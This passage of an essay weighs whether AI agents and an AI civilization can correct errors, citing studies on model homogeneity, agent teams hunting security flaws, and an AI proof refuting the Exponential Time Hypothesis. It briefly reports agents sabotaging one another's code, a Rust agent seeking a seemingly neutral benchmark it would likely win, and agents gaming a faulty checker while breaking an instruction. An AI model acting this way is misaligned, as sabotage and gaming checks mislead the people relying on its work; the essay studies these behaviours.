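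A group also needs a variety of ideas to criticize. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, comparing time to a river or to a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined answers that the original team had collected from 43 models. They found that about 90 per cent used the river, only 3 per cent used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. They also objected that nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and showed that changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Both objections are fair, but 90 per cent is still a high share for one metaphor.

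Anthropic also saw agents behave alike. When it asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built one of the same two kinds of program. They ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another. But organizing the same model differently can produce some variety. In a search for security flaws, Anthropic had 45 agents choose their own targets and review one another's findings, and had other agents work alone on assigned parts of the code. The teams found 266 flaws. The lone agents found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. Only 12 flaws were on both lists.

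### A belief that AI overturned

Despite their shared blind spots, AI systems have refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which computer scientists had relied on for about 25 years. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions, each of which contains three simple statements and requires at least one of them to be true. A puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices has 2^*n* possible combinations. People had found methods much faster than trying them all, but the time these methods needed still grew exponentially with *n*. The hypothesis was that this is true of every possible method. Researchers had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

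In October 2026 an OpenAI system proved the hypothesis false, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed every step. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said a Claude model had found the central method with no human input.

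These models had presumably learned from a literature that mostly assumed the hypothesis was true. So training on what people believe doesn't prevent a model from discovering that those beliefs are wrong. This is the best recent evidence for the optimistic view of error correction.

Mathematicians could accept the result quickly because Lean applies fixed rules to each step of a proof. A lone dissenter's valid proof passes no matter how many people or agents doubt the conclusion, or whether they all learned from the same books. People still must check that the statement Lean verified is the one they meant to prove, but that takes much less work than checking the whole argument.

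Vaid's agents also had an outside checker, but it was wrong. The agents learned to satisfy it, and its verdicts then spread the error through the team. A checker therefore helps only to the extent that it tests what people care about.

### Moral errors and outside checkers

Moral questions have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. People can check the factual parts of a moral dispute, such as whether a punishment reduces crime, and AIs may correct many moral errors that rest on false factual beliefs. But two sides that agree on all the facts may still disagree about whose suffering counts, as slaves and their masters did.

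Even agents that agree to a test may try to choose one that favors them. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began sabotaging one another's work. When the agents ran on Mythos 5, 98 per cent of these conflicts ended in a truce, and in several the agents held a contest to see whose version performed best. The losers accepted the results. But in one case the agent using Rust had looked for a measure that would seem neutral and would probably let it win.

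In training, developers can reward a model for every proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. They have no comparable checker for moral insight, so they have to rely mostly on people's approval or a written statement of values. AIs may therefore improve much faster at mathematics than at finding moral errors.

The experiments on groups of agents don't test moral correction directly. Vaid's agents broke a rule in their instructions, and Anthropic's groups missed an answer that the researchers already knew. To correct a moral error, a civilization would need members who could find fault with a value that nearly everyone shared, perhaps including their designers.

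The experiments are also brief, and most of the agents in them had no history together. Anthropic points out that agents have no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleague who remembers them. People might do badly under those conditions too. An AI civilization could have such institutions, and its members would probably be much better at weighing a lone objection, as Mythos 5 already is. So these results are more useful for designing teams of agents now than for predicting how a civilization of them would behave over centuries. The overlap in errors is more worrying because so far it has grown as models have improved.

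### Whether present AIs are universal explainers

In 2019 Deutsch did not count AI programs as people. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him to imagine a future model that had worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would change his mind.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis meets part of Deutsch's standard. It solved a famous problem with an idea no person had thought of, so it is now hard to argue that these systems only rearrange what people already know. The standard also requires that the system chose the problem for its own reasons, and finding a method without human help doesn't show that.

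Present AI systems still fail at some things that many people can do. When Anthropic had groups of agents spend 12 hours making a fantasy game, the results were all bad, with interfaces that nobody could understand. Deutsch attributes people's failures to learn to a lack of knowledge or interest, and an AI's failure to make a good game could be explained the same way, so he can't consistently treat it as proof that the AI isn't universal. Success in mathematics doesn't prove that a mind can understand everything else either, so whether present systems are universal remains an open question.

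If these systems are universal explainers, then Vaid's teams are another case of general intelligences failing to correct an error, even though their instructions had warned them about it. An optimist who denies that they are universal explainers can set those experiments aside, but can't then use the refutation as evidence that general intelligences correct their errors.
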